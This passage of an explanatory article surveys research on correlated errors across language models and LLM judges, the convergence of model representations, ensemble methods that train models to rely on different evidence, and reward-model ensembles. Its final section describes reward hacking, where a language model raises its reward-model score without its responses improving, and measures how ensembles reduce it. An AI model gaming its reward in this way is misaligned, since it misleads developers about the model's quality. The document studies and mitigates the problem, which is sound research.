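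The regression on the second leaderboard implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% of the time if both are one below. On the first leaderboard, the gap is only about five points, less than the effect of a shared architecture (7.6 points) or a shared developer (6.6 points).

Models with different names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no announced link between them.

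### Why both findings can be true

High accuracy limits how often two models can disagree, and CAPA corrects for this. The table shows three invented pairs of models, each answering 1,000 questions with five options.

| | Weak pair | Strong pair, unrelated errors | Strong pair, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Both right | 200 | 640 | 710 |
| Only one right | 400 | 320 | 180 |
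| Both wrong, same answer | 200 | 10 | 80 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Disagreement | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| CAPA | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both strong pairs disagree much less often than the weak pair, but one strong pair's errors are less similar than the weak pair's, while the other's are more similar. Someone who knew that two strong models disagreed on 21% or 35% of questions would also need to know their accuracy to tell whether their errors were more or less similar than the weak pair's.

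Yang and Wang's figures suggest that strong models' errors overlap. They say these models answer about 70% of questions correctly. Two unrelated models with 70% accuracy would disagree on about half of MMLU-Pro, and two with 75% accuracy would disagree on 43%. The observed disagreement was lower, at 16% to 38%. At 70% accuracy, that range corresponds to a CAPA between about 0.24 and 0.68, counting only each model's chosen answer. Disagreement at these rates can still change a study's result.

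However, models that use different evidence can still have a high CAPA. On the original red circles and blue squares, the shape rule and the colour rule make the same errors, so their CAPA is 1. When colour matches shape only half the time, their CAPA falls to 0.

### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges, but similarity and score still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

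Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Shared mistakes are enough to produce such a bias. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. Kim, Garg and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones. In the table above, both partners are 80% accurate, but using a strong model's answers as the key would give its partner a score of 79% if their errors overlap and 65% if they don't.

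Goel and colleagues' evidence is correlational. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Similarity also seems to matter when one model trains on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger model improved more when the two were less alike (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Adjusting for differences in accuracy shrank the correlation to −0.35.

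### Tempting answers and faulty keys

CAPA's imaginary models spread their errors evenly over questions and wrong options, but real questions vary in difficulty, and some have one especially tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap may come from the questions rather than from anything distinctive that the models share.

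Question difficulty could also create a false trend. Strong models fail mainly on the hardest questions, and if those have the most tempting wrong answers, errors will look more alike as accuracy rises. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for difficulty.

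Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. To judge a pair from their 38 models, they calculate how often the other 36 give the same wrong answer on each question and use that rate as the baseline for chance agreement. This method can identify pairs that are unusually alike, but not whether models in general have become more alike, because a mistake that all models share becomes part of the baseline.

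They also measured how differently the models write by testing how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the association was modest (a correlation of about −0.22 after adjustments). Tieman and Markou think it was modest partly because the models, which came from 20 providers, had little diversity to measure.

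An error in a benchmark's answer key can look like a mistake shared by many models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of those questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, so either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong.

Faulty answer keys matter most for accurate models. Suppose two models each make independent errors on 5% of two-option questions, and the key is wrong on 3%. Each model would appear to be wrong on about 8% of questions, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.33.

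### Measurements on models from 2026

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the paper compared those choices with reference labels on RewardBench, which covers a range of tasks, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. The table gives average accuracy and the average correlation between two judges' errors.

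| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, the three judges in the last row made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their accuracy and correlation imply that when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The judges come from three companies, so a shared developer doesn't explain the overlap.

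Accuracy alone doesn't explain the correlated errors either. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three judges were 21 points less accurate, but their errors were just as correlated. The judges may share a standard of safety that differs from the one used to label the data.

Hossain and colleagues estimated how hard each item was from the open-weight models' errors, then adjusted for that difficulty. The average correlation among all six strong judges hardly changed on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The adjustment may miss items that are hard only for strong models.

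It may also miss faulty labels. Having about 5% of the RewardBench labels wrong could alone produce a correlation near 0.56. But faulty labels would also make strong and weak judges appear to err together, and the correlation between those groups was only 0.07. That correlation fits a faulty-label rate of about 3%, if the weak judges did as well on mislabelled items as on the rest. So faulty labels could explain some of the overlap, but probably not all of it.

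The cause remains unclear. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning to test whether this training makes errors more alike. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Other measurements from 2026 also show that using models from different developers makes their errors only slightly more independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

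*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

One exception to the trend is in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compares how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among the weaker models. If this pattern held on other tasks, the strongest models would be the least alike.

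*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests 12 models on everyday situations with a misleading detail. The five most similar pairs all came from a cluster of weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the paper measures similarity by the share of questions that both models failed, without correcting for accuracy. Two weak models score high on that measure even when their errors are unrelated, and a model that seldom fails scores low when paired with any other.

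There is good evidence, including from 2026 models, that strong models share more mistakes than chance predicts. The evidence that this overlap grows with capability is weaker, because accurate models are also more affected by faulty answer keys and tempting wrong answers. An auditor who wants models with independent errors has to measure the overlap on the task in question, since neither a high score nor a different developer guarantees independence.

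### Do models represent the world in the same way?

Models might also be converging internally. Each layer of a model turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. If we treat these lists as points in space, we can see which inputs the model places close together.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested the hypothesis on 1,024 captioned images. They compared vision models with language models in 204 pairs, using local and global measures.

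A local measure compares only nearest neighbours. For each image, it takes the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the image's own caption in the language model, then counts how many of those captions belong to those images. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

A global measure uses all the distances. For centred kernel alignment, or CKA, one makes a table for each model with the similarity of every pair of inputs, adjusted so that each row and column averages zero. If the entries are *K*ij and *M*ij, then

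CKA = Σ *K*ij*M*ij / √(Σ *K*ij² × Σ *M*ij²).

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. A wider layer produces longer lists of numbers, and with a limited number of inputs, even unrelated long lists have a CKA well above zero. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the best match is higher by chance alone.

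To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recalculated the best score, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. For a raw score *s* above τ, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), and otherwise it is zero. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis and does not refute it.

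#### Replies to both hypotheses

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that global convergence is still an open question. They trace the loss of the CKA trend to the calibration of the best match over all layers. In one model family, LLaMA-1, this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each network, calibrated CKA still rose with model size.

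Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs and concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the test becomes stricter as the set grows. The ten nearest of 100,000 images are much closer to the original than the ten nearest of 1,000, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, overlap stayed nearly stable in most of their tests.

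Good evidence therefore supports the view that models roughly agree on which inputs they represent as close together. Whether their representations are alike in other ways depends on the measure used. The language models in Gröger and colleagues' main test were BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

#### Similar representations, different evidence

Two models can agree perfectly about neighbours and still use different evidence. In the toy collection, a network that represents only shape groups the red circles together and the blue squares together, and so does a network that represents only colour. Calibration wouldn't reveal the difference, because their neighbourhoods really do match completely on these images. To reveal it, one would have to add blue circles, which the first network would place with the other circles and the second with the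 squares.

Two models can also have the same representation and use it differently. For example, if a layer in both models records shape and colour, one model's later layers could use shape while the other's use colour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network, can have similar representations but compute different functions, and can have different representations but compute similar functions.

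An intervention gives stronger evidence than a similarity score. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to translate one model's internal state into another's and use it to change the second model's output. All three pairs of ordinary text-generating models had detectably similar representations, but the transfer worked for only one pair. Mistral-7B had some of the best-matched translations, but they had no measurable effect on its text.

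## Can models be trained to use different evidence on purpose?

Models trained separately can still rely on the same evidence. Developers often combine the predictions of a group of models, called an ensemble, for example by averaging them. In an ordinary ensemble, the models differ only in their seeds. Simplicity bias affects every training run, so all the models can learn the same shortcut. Averaging their predictions (or scores, for reward models) then preserves the mistakes they share. The models in a diverse ensemble are trained to fit the same data while relying on different evidence.

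Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested an ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained only on pictures of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so the bird and the background each predicted the label perfectly. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. The ensemble's two networks, which had different seeds, scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Picking the better network using a few labelled pictures from the test setting raised this only to 36.0%, so probably neither network relied much on the bird.

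Models trained from different seeds can also learn to use the same mixture of cues. In an artificial task with three cues, separately trained models each relied about equally on all three. Models that share most of their parts may differ even less. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes this problem for several heads on one frozen network. The heads share the same representation, labels and training objective, so they can end up making similar predictions even when their internal values differ.

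### DivDis

Lee and colleagues proposed a method called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". Besides the labelled training data, it needs unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model, called target data. It trains one network with several heads and then keeps one of them:

1. Train every head to predict the labels of the training data.
2. At the same time, run the heads on the target data and penalise each pair of heads for how much one head's answers reveal about the other's.
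3. Penalise any head whose overall mix of answers on the target data is far from an expected mix, so that a head cannot avoid the second penalty by always giving the same answer.
4. After training, label a few target cases on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The first three steps minimise a single loss,

Σ *L*(*i*) + λ₁ Σ *I*(*i*, *j*) + λ₂ Σ *R*(*i*),

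where *L*(*i*) is head *i*'s loss on the labelled data, *R*(*i*) is the penalty for an unexpected mix of answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. *I*(*i*, *j*) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) ) ].

The sum runs over every pair of answers, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of cases in which head *i* answers *a* and head *j* answers *b*. Mutual information is zero if the two heads' answers are statistically independent.

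DivDis penalises mutual information between heads rather than simply rewarding disagreement. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another head disagrees with it completely but uses exactly the same evidence, so their mutual information is at the maximum.

#### DivDis on circles and squares

Suppose the labelled data are the original red circles and blue squares. Four rules fit them equally well. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between two heads that each follow one of these rules, for three possible sets of unlabelled images. In each set, the kinds of image are equally common.

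| Rules of the two heads for answering "yes" | Red circles and blue squares | All four kinds of image | Blue circles and red squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red; red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red; circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red; red and circle | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Red and circle; red or circle | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

DivDis needs unlabelled images on which the two cues predict different labels. If the unlabelled images are like the training images, every pair of heads gets the same penalty. When all four kinds of image are equally common, the colour rule and the shape rule are the only pair with no mutual information. One head therefore learns colour and the other learns shape, even though the network gets no information about which cue the task is about.

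A single labelled blue circle can then decide between the heads. The shape head answers "yes" and the colour head answers "no", so one of them must be wrong. In the toy data, 10% of labels are exceptions, so one label picks the right head 90% of the time. The majority of three such labels picks it 97% of the time, and the majority of five 99%. Labelling a red circle would be a waste, because both heads give the same answer. (Auditors can choose test inputs by the same principle.)

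Lee and colleagues also prove how many randomly chosen target labels are enough. With *N* heads, and a gap Δ between the error rates of the best head and the second best,

*m* = 2 (ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

labels identify the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. On a balanced mix of the four kinds of image, the shape head has an error rate of 10% and the colour head 50%, so Δ is 0.4. For 95% confidence, the formula gives 55 labels. This is a cautious guarantee that holds for any set of heads, but it also counts labels on images where the heads agree, which is why a handful of well-chosen labels can do the same job.

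The labels must come from someone who knows what the task is about. DivDis reduces how much of this knowledge a developer needs, but doesn't eliminate the need for it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could instead choose between heads by looking at heatmaps. This worked when one head used a digit on one side of the image and the second used a photograph on the opposite side. It would not help if one head used the colour of a red circle and the second used its shape, because both are in the same place.

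#### Results

In the main tests, every training example had both the intended cue and a shortcut, and the two always matched. The table gives worst-group accuracy. JTT and Group DRO are earlier methods that give extra weight to training examples or groups that the model handles badly.

| Intended cue and shortcut | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
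| Open mouth; lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Wavy hair; high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Relation between two sentences; negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

JTT and Group DRO were at a disadvantage, because the training data contained no cases that went against the shortcut and neither method uses unlabelled target data. A comparison with methods that did get labelled target data is fairer. On the birds and one set of faces, DivDis with four labelled target examples did better than two of these methods did with 128. But on wavy hair it did worse than ordinary training, so finding a second function does not always produce a better one.

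Lee and colleagues also tried chest X-rays, where a classifier can detect a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the classifier's score from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get this modest gain, they had to know about the shortcut already, because they chose unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain.

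### Agree to Disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. The first model learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. The second also has to fit the labels, but pays a penalty when it agrees with the first on a set of unlabelled images. Its loss is

*L*(*h*₂) + α × average of *A*(*x*),

where *L*(*h*₂) is the loss on the labelled data, α is the weight on disagreement, and, for each unlabelled image *x*,

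*A*(*x*) = −ln [ *p*₁(no) *p*₂(yes) + *p*₁(yes) *p*₂(no) ].

The bracketed term is the probability that answers drawn from the two models differ. Suppose the first model follows colour and gives a red square a 90% probability of "yes". The penalty is 1.71 if the second model also gives 90%, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 0.20 if it gives 10%.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works on a version of the toy case that has no exceptions. If the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data consist only of blue circles and red squares, the best second model uses shape and ignores colour.

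One experiment used the same kind of paired digits and photographs as Shah and colleagues, but in the test only the photograph predicted the label. Ordinary training gave 50.0% accuracy, which is chance. The new method reached 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test setting, but only 58.0% when they showed other objects, such as frogs and cats.

Results on natural datasets were mixed. On Camelyon17, where a model must detect tumours in tissue images from new hospitals, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and to 88.8% with images from a different hospital. On Office-Home, which contains photographs and drawings of everyday items, the gain for a single model was within the noise.

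The second model can also disagree without learning a new cue. Suppose the unlabelled images of circles and squares are darker than the training images. A model could follow colour in bright images and reverse the colour rule in dark ones. It would fit every label and disagree with the first model on every unlabelled image without using shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning another cue.

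### How often should the cues conflict?

Each method works best with a particular share of conflict cases, so having some is not enough. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the digit and the photograph matched in the unlabelled images. Agree to Disagree did best when they never matched, and DivDis when they matched half the time. Accuracy dropped by up to 30 points when the share was not the best one for the method.

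In the toy case, if the unlabelled images are only blue circles and red squares, the shape rule and the colour rule always give opposite answers, so DivDis gives that pair the maximum penalty. The last two pairs in the table get a lower penalty because at least one head gives the same answer to every unlabelled image. The penalty on the mix of answers discourages this, but a head can avoid both penalties by giving every conflict case a 50% probability, which makes its answers useless.

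Agree to Disagree can fail on the balanced mix. On a red circle, the label pushes the second model towards "yes", but the first model also answers "yes", so the penalty pushes the second towards "no". If α is large enough, the second model answers "no" to everything red and "yes" to everything blue, which is the colour rule reversed. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same happens in a similar task with two numerical cues. In the toy case, a developer would notice the reversed rule immediately because it would be only 10% accurate on held-out images, but the ensemble would still lack a model that uses shape.

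A developer has to identify two cues before counting how often they match, but the methods are most useful when nobody has identified the shortcut. Trying both methods is a reasonable precaution because they fail on different mixes.

The results also depend on the choice of network. On standard benchmarks, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made one architecture generalise well and another do no better than guessing, and other data that reversed the result. An auditor who runs one of these methods and finds no alternative model therefore has only weak evidence that the task can be done in just one way. Finding an equally accurate model that uses other evidence is much more informative, because it proves that accuracy does not determine which evidence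 a model uses.

### Independence at the training examples

A method by Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, doesn't ask models to disagree on unlabelled images. It compares their input gradients at the training examples. An input gradient lists how much a model's output would change with a tiny change in each number that makes up the input. For two models with gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂, the penalty is

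cos²(*g*₁, *g*₂) = (*g*₁ · *g*₂)² / ( |*g*₁|² |*g*₂|² ).

It is zero if the two models' gradients are at right angles, which means that tiny random changes to the input affect their outputs in unrelated ways.

Suppose the input is just two numbers, redness and roundness. A model that uses only colour has a gradient along (1, 0), and one that uses only shape has a gradient along (0, 1), so the penalty is zero. If the second model weighted both cues equally, its gradient would be along (1, 1), and the penalty would be 0.5. We can calculate the penalty in both cases at a red circle, without showing the models a blue one.

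Real images consist of thousands of numbers, and then the penalty alone produces useless models. Two models can have gradients at right angles because each relies on a different pixel. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty. They use unlabelled images to learn how natural images vary, then penalise the part of each model's gradient that points towards unnatural changes, such as a change to one isolated pixel. With *P* for the operation that keeps only the natural part of a gradient, the penalty is

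|*P*(*g*) − *g*|².

This brings back the need for unlabelled data, ideally of the kind that the model will meet in use.

They tested the method on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four images matched the label, but in each of the four tests only one did. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in the group for each test.

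| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 99.7% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| Gradient penalty, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties and fine-tuning, 8 models | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
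| Training on data from the test setting | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

A set of eight models trained with both penalties found more than a set of 1,024 trained with the gradient penalty alone. Fine-tuning each model on only the parts of the image to which it was most sensitive brought it close to what the same kind of network could learn from the right data. However, the unlabelled images included the test images, with every combination of the four parts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works without target data.

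#### Who picks the model?

The figures in the table hold only if someone always picks the best model for each test. Held-out accuracy can't guide that choice. When Teney and colleagues applied their method to Camelyon17, accuracy on familiar hospitals was unrelated to accuracy on new ones, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another.

A small labelled sample was enough for selection, though. Accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, correlated at 0.999 with accuracy on the full test set. With perfect selection, the method raised accuracy on the test hospitals from 68.4% to 82.5%. This gain of 14 points is similar to Agree to Disagree's 13, but the final score is lower than that method's 93.1% because the two experiments started from different networks.

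The whole group of models may be more useful to an auditor than the best one. Teney and colleagues propose measuring how underspecified a task is by counting the models that satisfy the penalties and still fit the data. They also point out that a model can do well on a shifted test by accident, so one good result outside the training source doesn't prove that the model uses the right evidence.

#### How many models?

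Nobody knows in advance how many cues predict the label. On similar collages, Lee and colleagues got 66.5% on house numbers with two DivDis heads and 75.1% with four, which makes sense when there are four cues to find. But Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two models, even when the unlabelled data suited the method poorly. Adding models can uncover more cues, but it apparently doesn't make up for unsuitable unlabelled data.

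Teney and colleagues set an upper limit on the number of models by estimating how many independent ways the images vary, which was about 24 for the collages. Groups of four to 24 models worked well, and larger groups did not. But the estimate only limits how many models could be independent of each other, and with 24 models, each one tended to cover a smaller piece of a cue. A developer can also watch the training loss, since some models may fail to fit the labels if the group is too large.

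### Disagreement on hard training examples

For a large collection such as ImageNet, it's hard to say what a suitable set of unlabelled conflict images would be. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid the question by making models disagree on training examples that the ensemble finds difficult. They use the penalty from Agree to Disagree, but multiply it for each example by a weight,

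*w* = *c* / *C*²,

where *c* is the ensemble's loss on the example and *C* is its average loss on the current batch of examples. Harder examples thus get more weight. The square also keeps the weights small early in training, when the ensemble does badly on everything. If the average loss is 2, an example with twice that loss gets a weight of 1. Once the average has fallen to 0.5, an example with twice the average loss gets a weight of 4.

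To save computation, they apply the penalty to one random pair of models at a time rather than comparing all pairs at each step, since an ensemble of 50 models has 1,225 pairs. They also start from a pretrained vision transformer and train only its last two layers.

On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, a single model got 37.9% right. Averaging the predictions of 50 models raised this to 38.8% when the models differed only in their seeds, 42.5% when they also differed in their training settings, and 50.6% when they were trained with the new method. With five models, the new method got 43.0%, while DivDis and Agree to Disagree, which used a separate unlabelled set, got 36.3% and 37.8%.

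These gains do not show that the models use different cues. In the toy case, the hard examples are the 10% of exceptions, such as a red circle labelled "no". The shape rule and the colour rule give the same answer on all of them, so training models to disagree there could not separate the rules. The method can separate two cues only if they conflict on some hard training examples.

Forced disagreement can also go too far. Rubinstein and colleagues counted how many different answers five models gave to each image. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted images, the average was 5.00 even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At most one of five different answers can be right, so these models' average accuracy was no higher than about 20%. They may be useful for flagging unusual inputs, but they are not equally accurate models of the task. Another version, which was best at detecting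 unfamiliar kinds of object, averaged only 1.36 different answers on ordinary photographs and more than four on unfamiliar ones.

### Does this work for language models?

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. The DivDis tests also included sentence pairs, but a classifier for sentence pairs has only three possible answers, while a language model has to predict the next word from a vocabulary of thousands.

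*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tests several ways of making models differ without target data. The first method produced the networks that use photographs instead of digits. It trains a network, finds the three strongest directions in each layer's weights, trains a new network that cannot use them, and repeats this many times. Replacing a photograph with one from the other class did not change the predictions in the first round, but it made more than 60% of them wrong in later rounds. The later networks also made more errors on ordinary held-out images.

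The same technique did little for larger networks trained on ImageNet. The test measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort images into 100 new categories using the representations of the whole ensemble. Blocking the strongest directions gave 30.4% accuracy, about the same as changing only the seeds (29.8%), probably because the networks had relearned the same features in a different arrangement. Directly penalising similarity between representations, as measured by CKA, worked better, at 35.7%. A single network four times as wide reached only 25.1%. An ensemble with more varied representations evidently retains more information about an image, but this test doesn't show which cues each network used for its original task.

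None of the techniques clearly helped language models. The experiment trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. An ensemble with different seeds had an average loss of 7.68. Five versions of the CKA penalty gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72. Other variants rewarded models for making different predictions, or gave extra weight to words that earlier models had predicted badly or with little confidence. Their losses were between 7.65 and 7.69, and differences this small could be noise.

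The CKA penalty made the language models' representations less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss remained as similar as before. This suggests that the penalty rearranged the models' internal numbers without changing much about how they predict words. Rewarding models for making different predictions avoids this problem, but a model can then earn the reward by making new mistakes.

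All these penalties applied to the same stories the models were learning to predict. DivDis succeeded on sentence pairs using unlabelled examples in which the negation words no longer matched the label. The language models had no such texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would learn different cues if trained to disagree on texts where the cues conflict.

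## Do ensembles of reward models stop reward hacking?

Developers also use ensembles when they train language models, by having several reward models score the same response. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. In the usual method, the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that people prefer response B to response A:

*P*(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

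where *r* is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance.

There are two common ways to use the scores. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Either way, a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. In reward hacking, the score rises but the responses don't get better.

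Optimisation itself causes distribution shift by moving the language model towards responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, where equally accurate reward models may disagree.

### Twenty-five equally accurate reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), including D'Amour and Heller, tested whether reward models are underspecified. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

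The largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out data for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for assistant replies and 91.3% for factual consistency. The standard deviation between models was at most 0.8 points. Two models that are each 71% accurate could still disagree on up to 58% of pairs. When two of the largest models chose between two summaries from the starting model, they made the same choice 86% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 78% if they did not.

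Choosing from more candidates widened the gap between the reward models' scores. Before selection, the average score of a Reddit summary was 0.67. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 with the reward model used to pick it, 2.63 with models that had the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 with models that had a different one. So about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when models from a different pretraining run scored the summary. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of new responses also became less similar, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

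### Combining the scores

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, the models had different pretraining seeds, while in others they shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

The researchers first had to make the reward models' scores comparable. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between the scores, so preference data can't determine this constant. If one model's scores were all ten points lower, its score would always be the minimum. They therefore trained the reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each preference pair close to zero.

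The table shows results for the largest reward models on Reddit summaries. It gives the share of prompts for which a still larger reward model, used only for evaluation, scored the best of 64 summaries above an ordinary one from the starting model. With a single reward model, the share was 85.3%.

| How the ensemble combines scores | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
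| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The more cautious rules did slightly better than taking the mean, but only with smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward harder than best-of-*n* selection does. The next table shows the evaluator's average score for assistant replies after training against the smallest reward models. The ensembles averaged their members' rewards.

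| Reward used in training | Stronger penalty (0.1) | Weaker penalty (0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.22 |

With the stronger penalty, the three rewards worked about equally well. Weakening the penalty led to severe reward hacking with the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble, but only a modest decline with the pretraining ensemble. With the largest reward models, the weaker penalty improved the evaluator's score with all three rewards.

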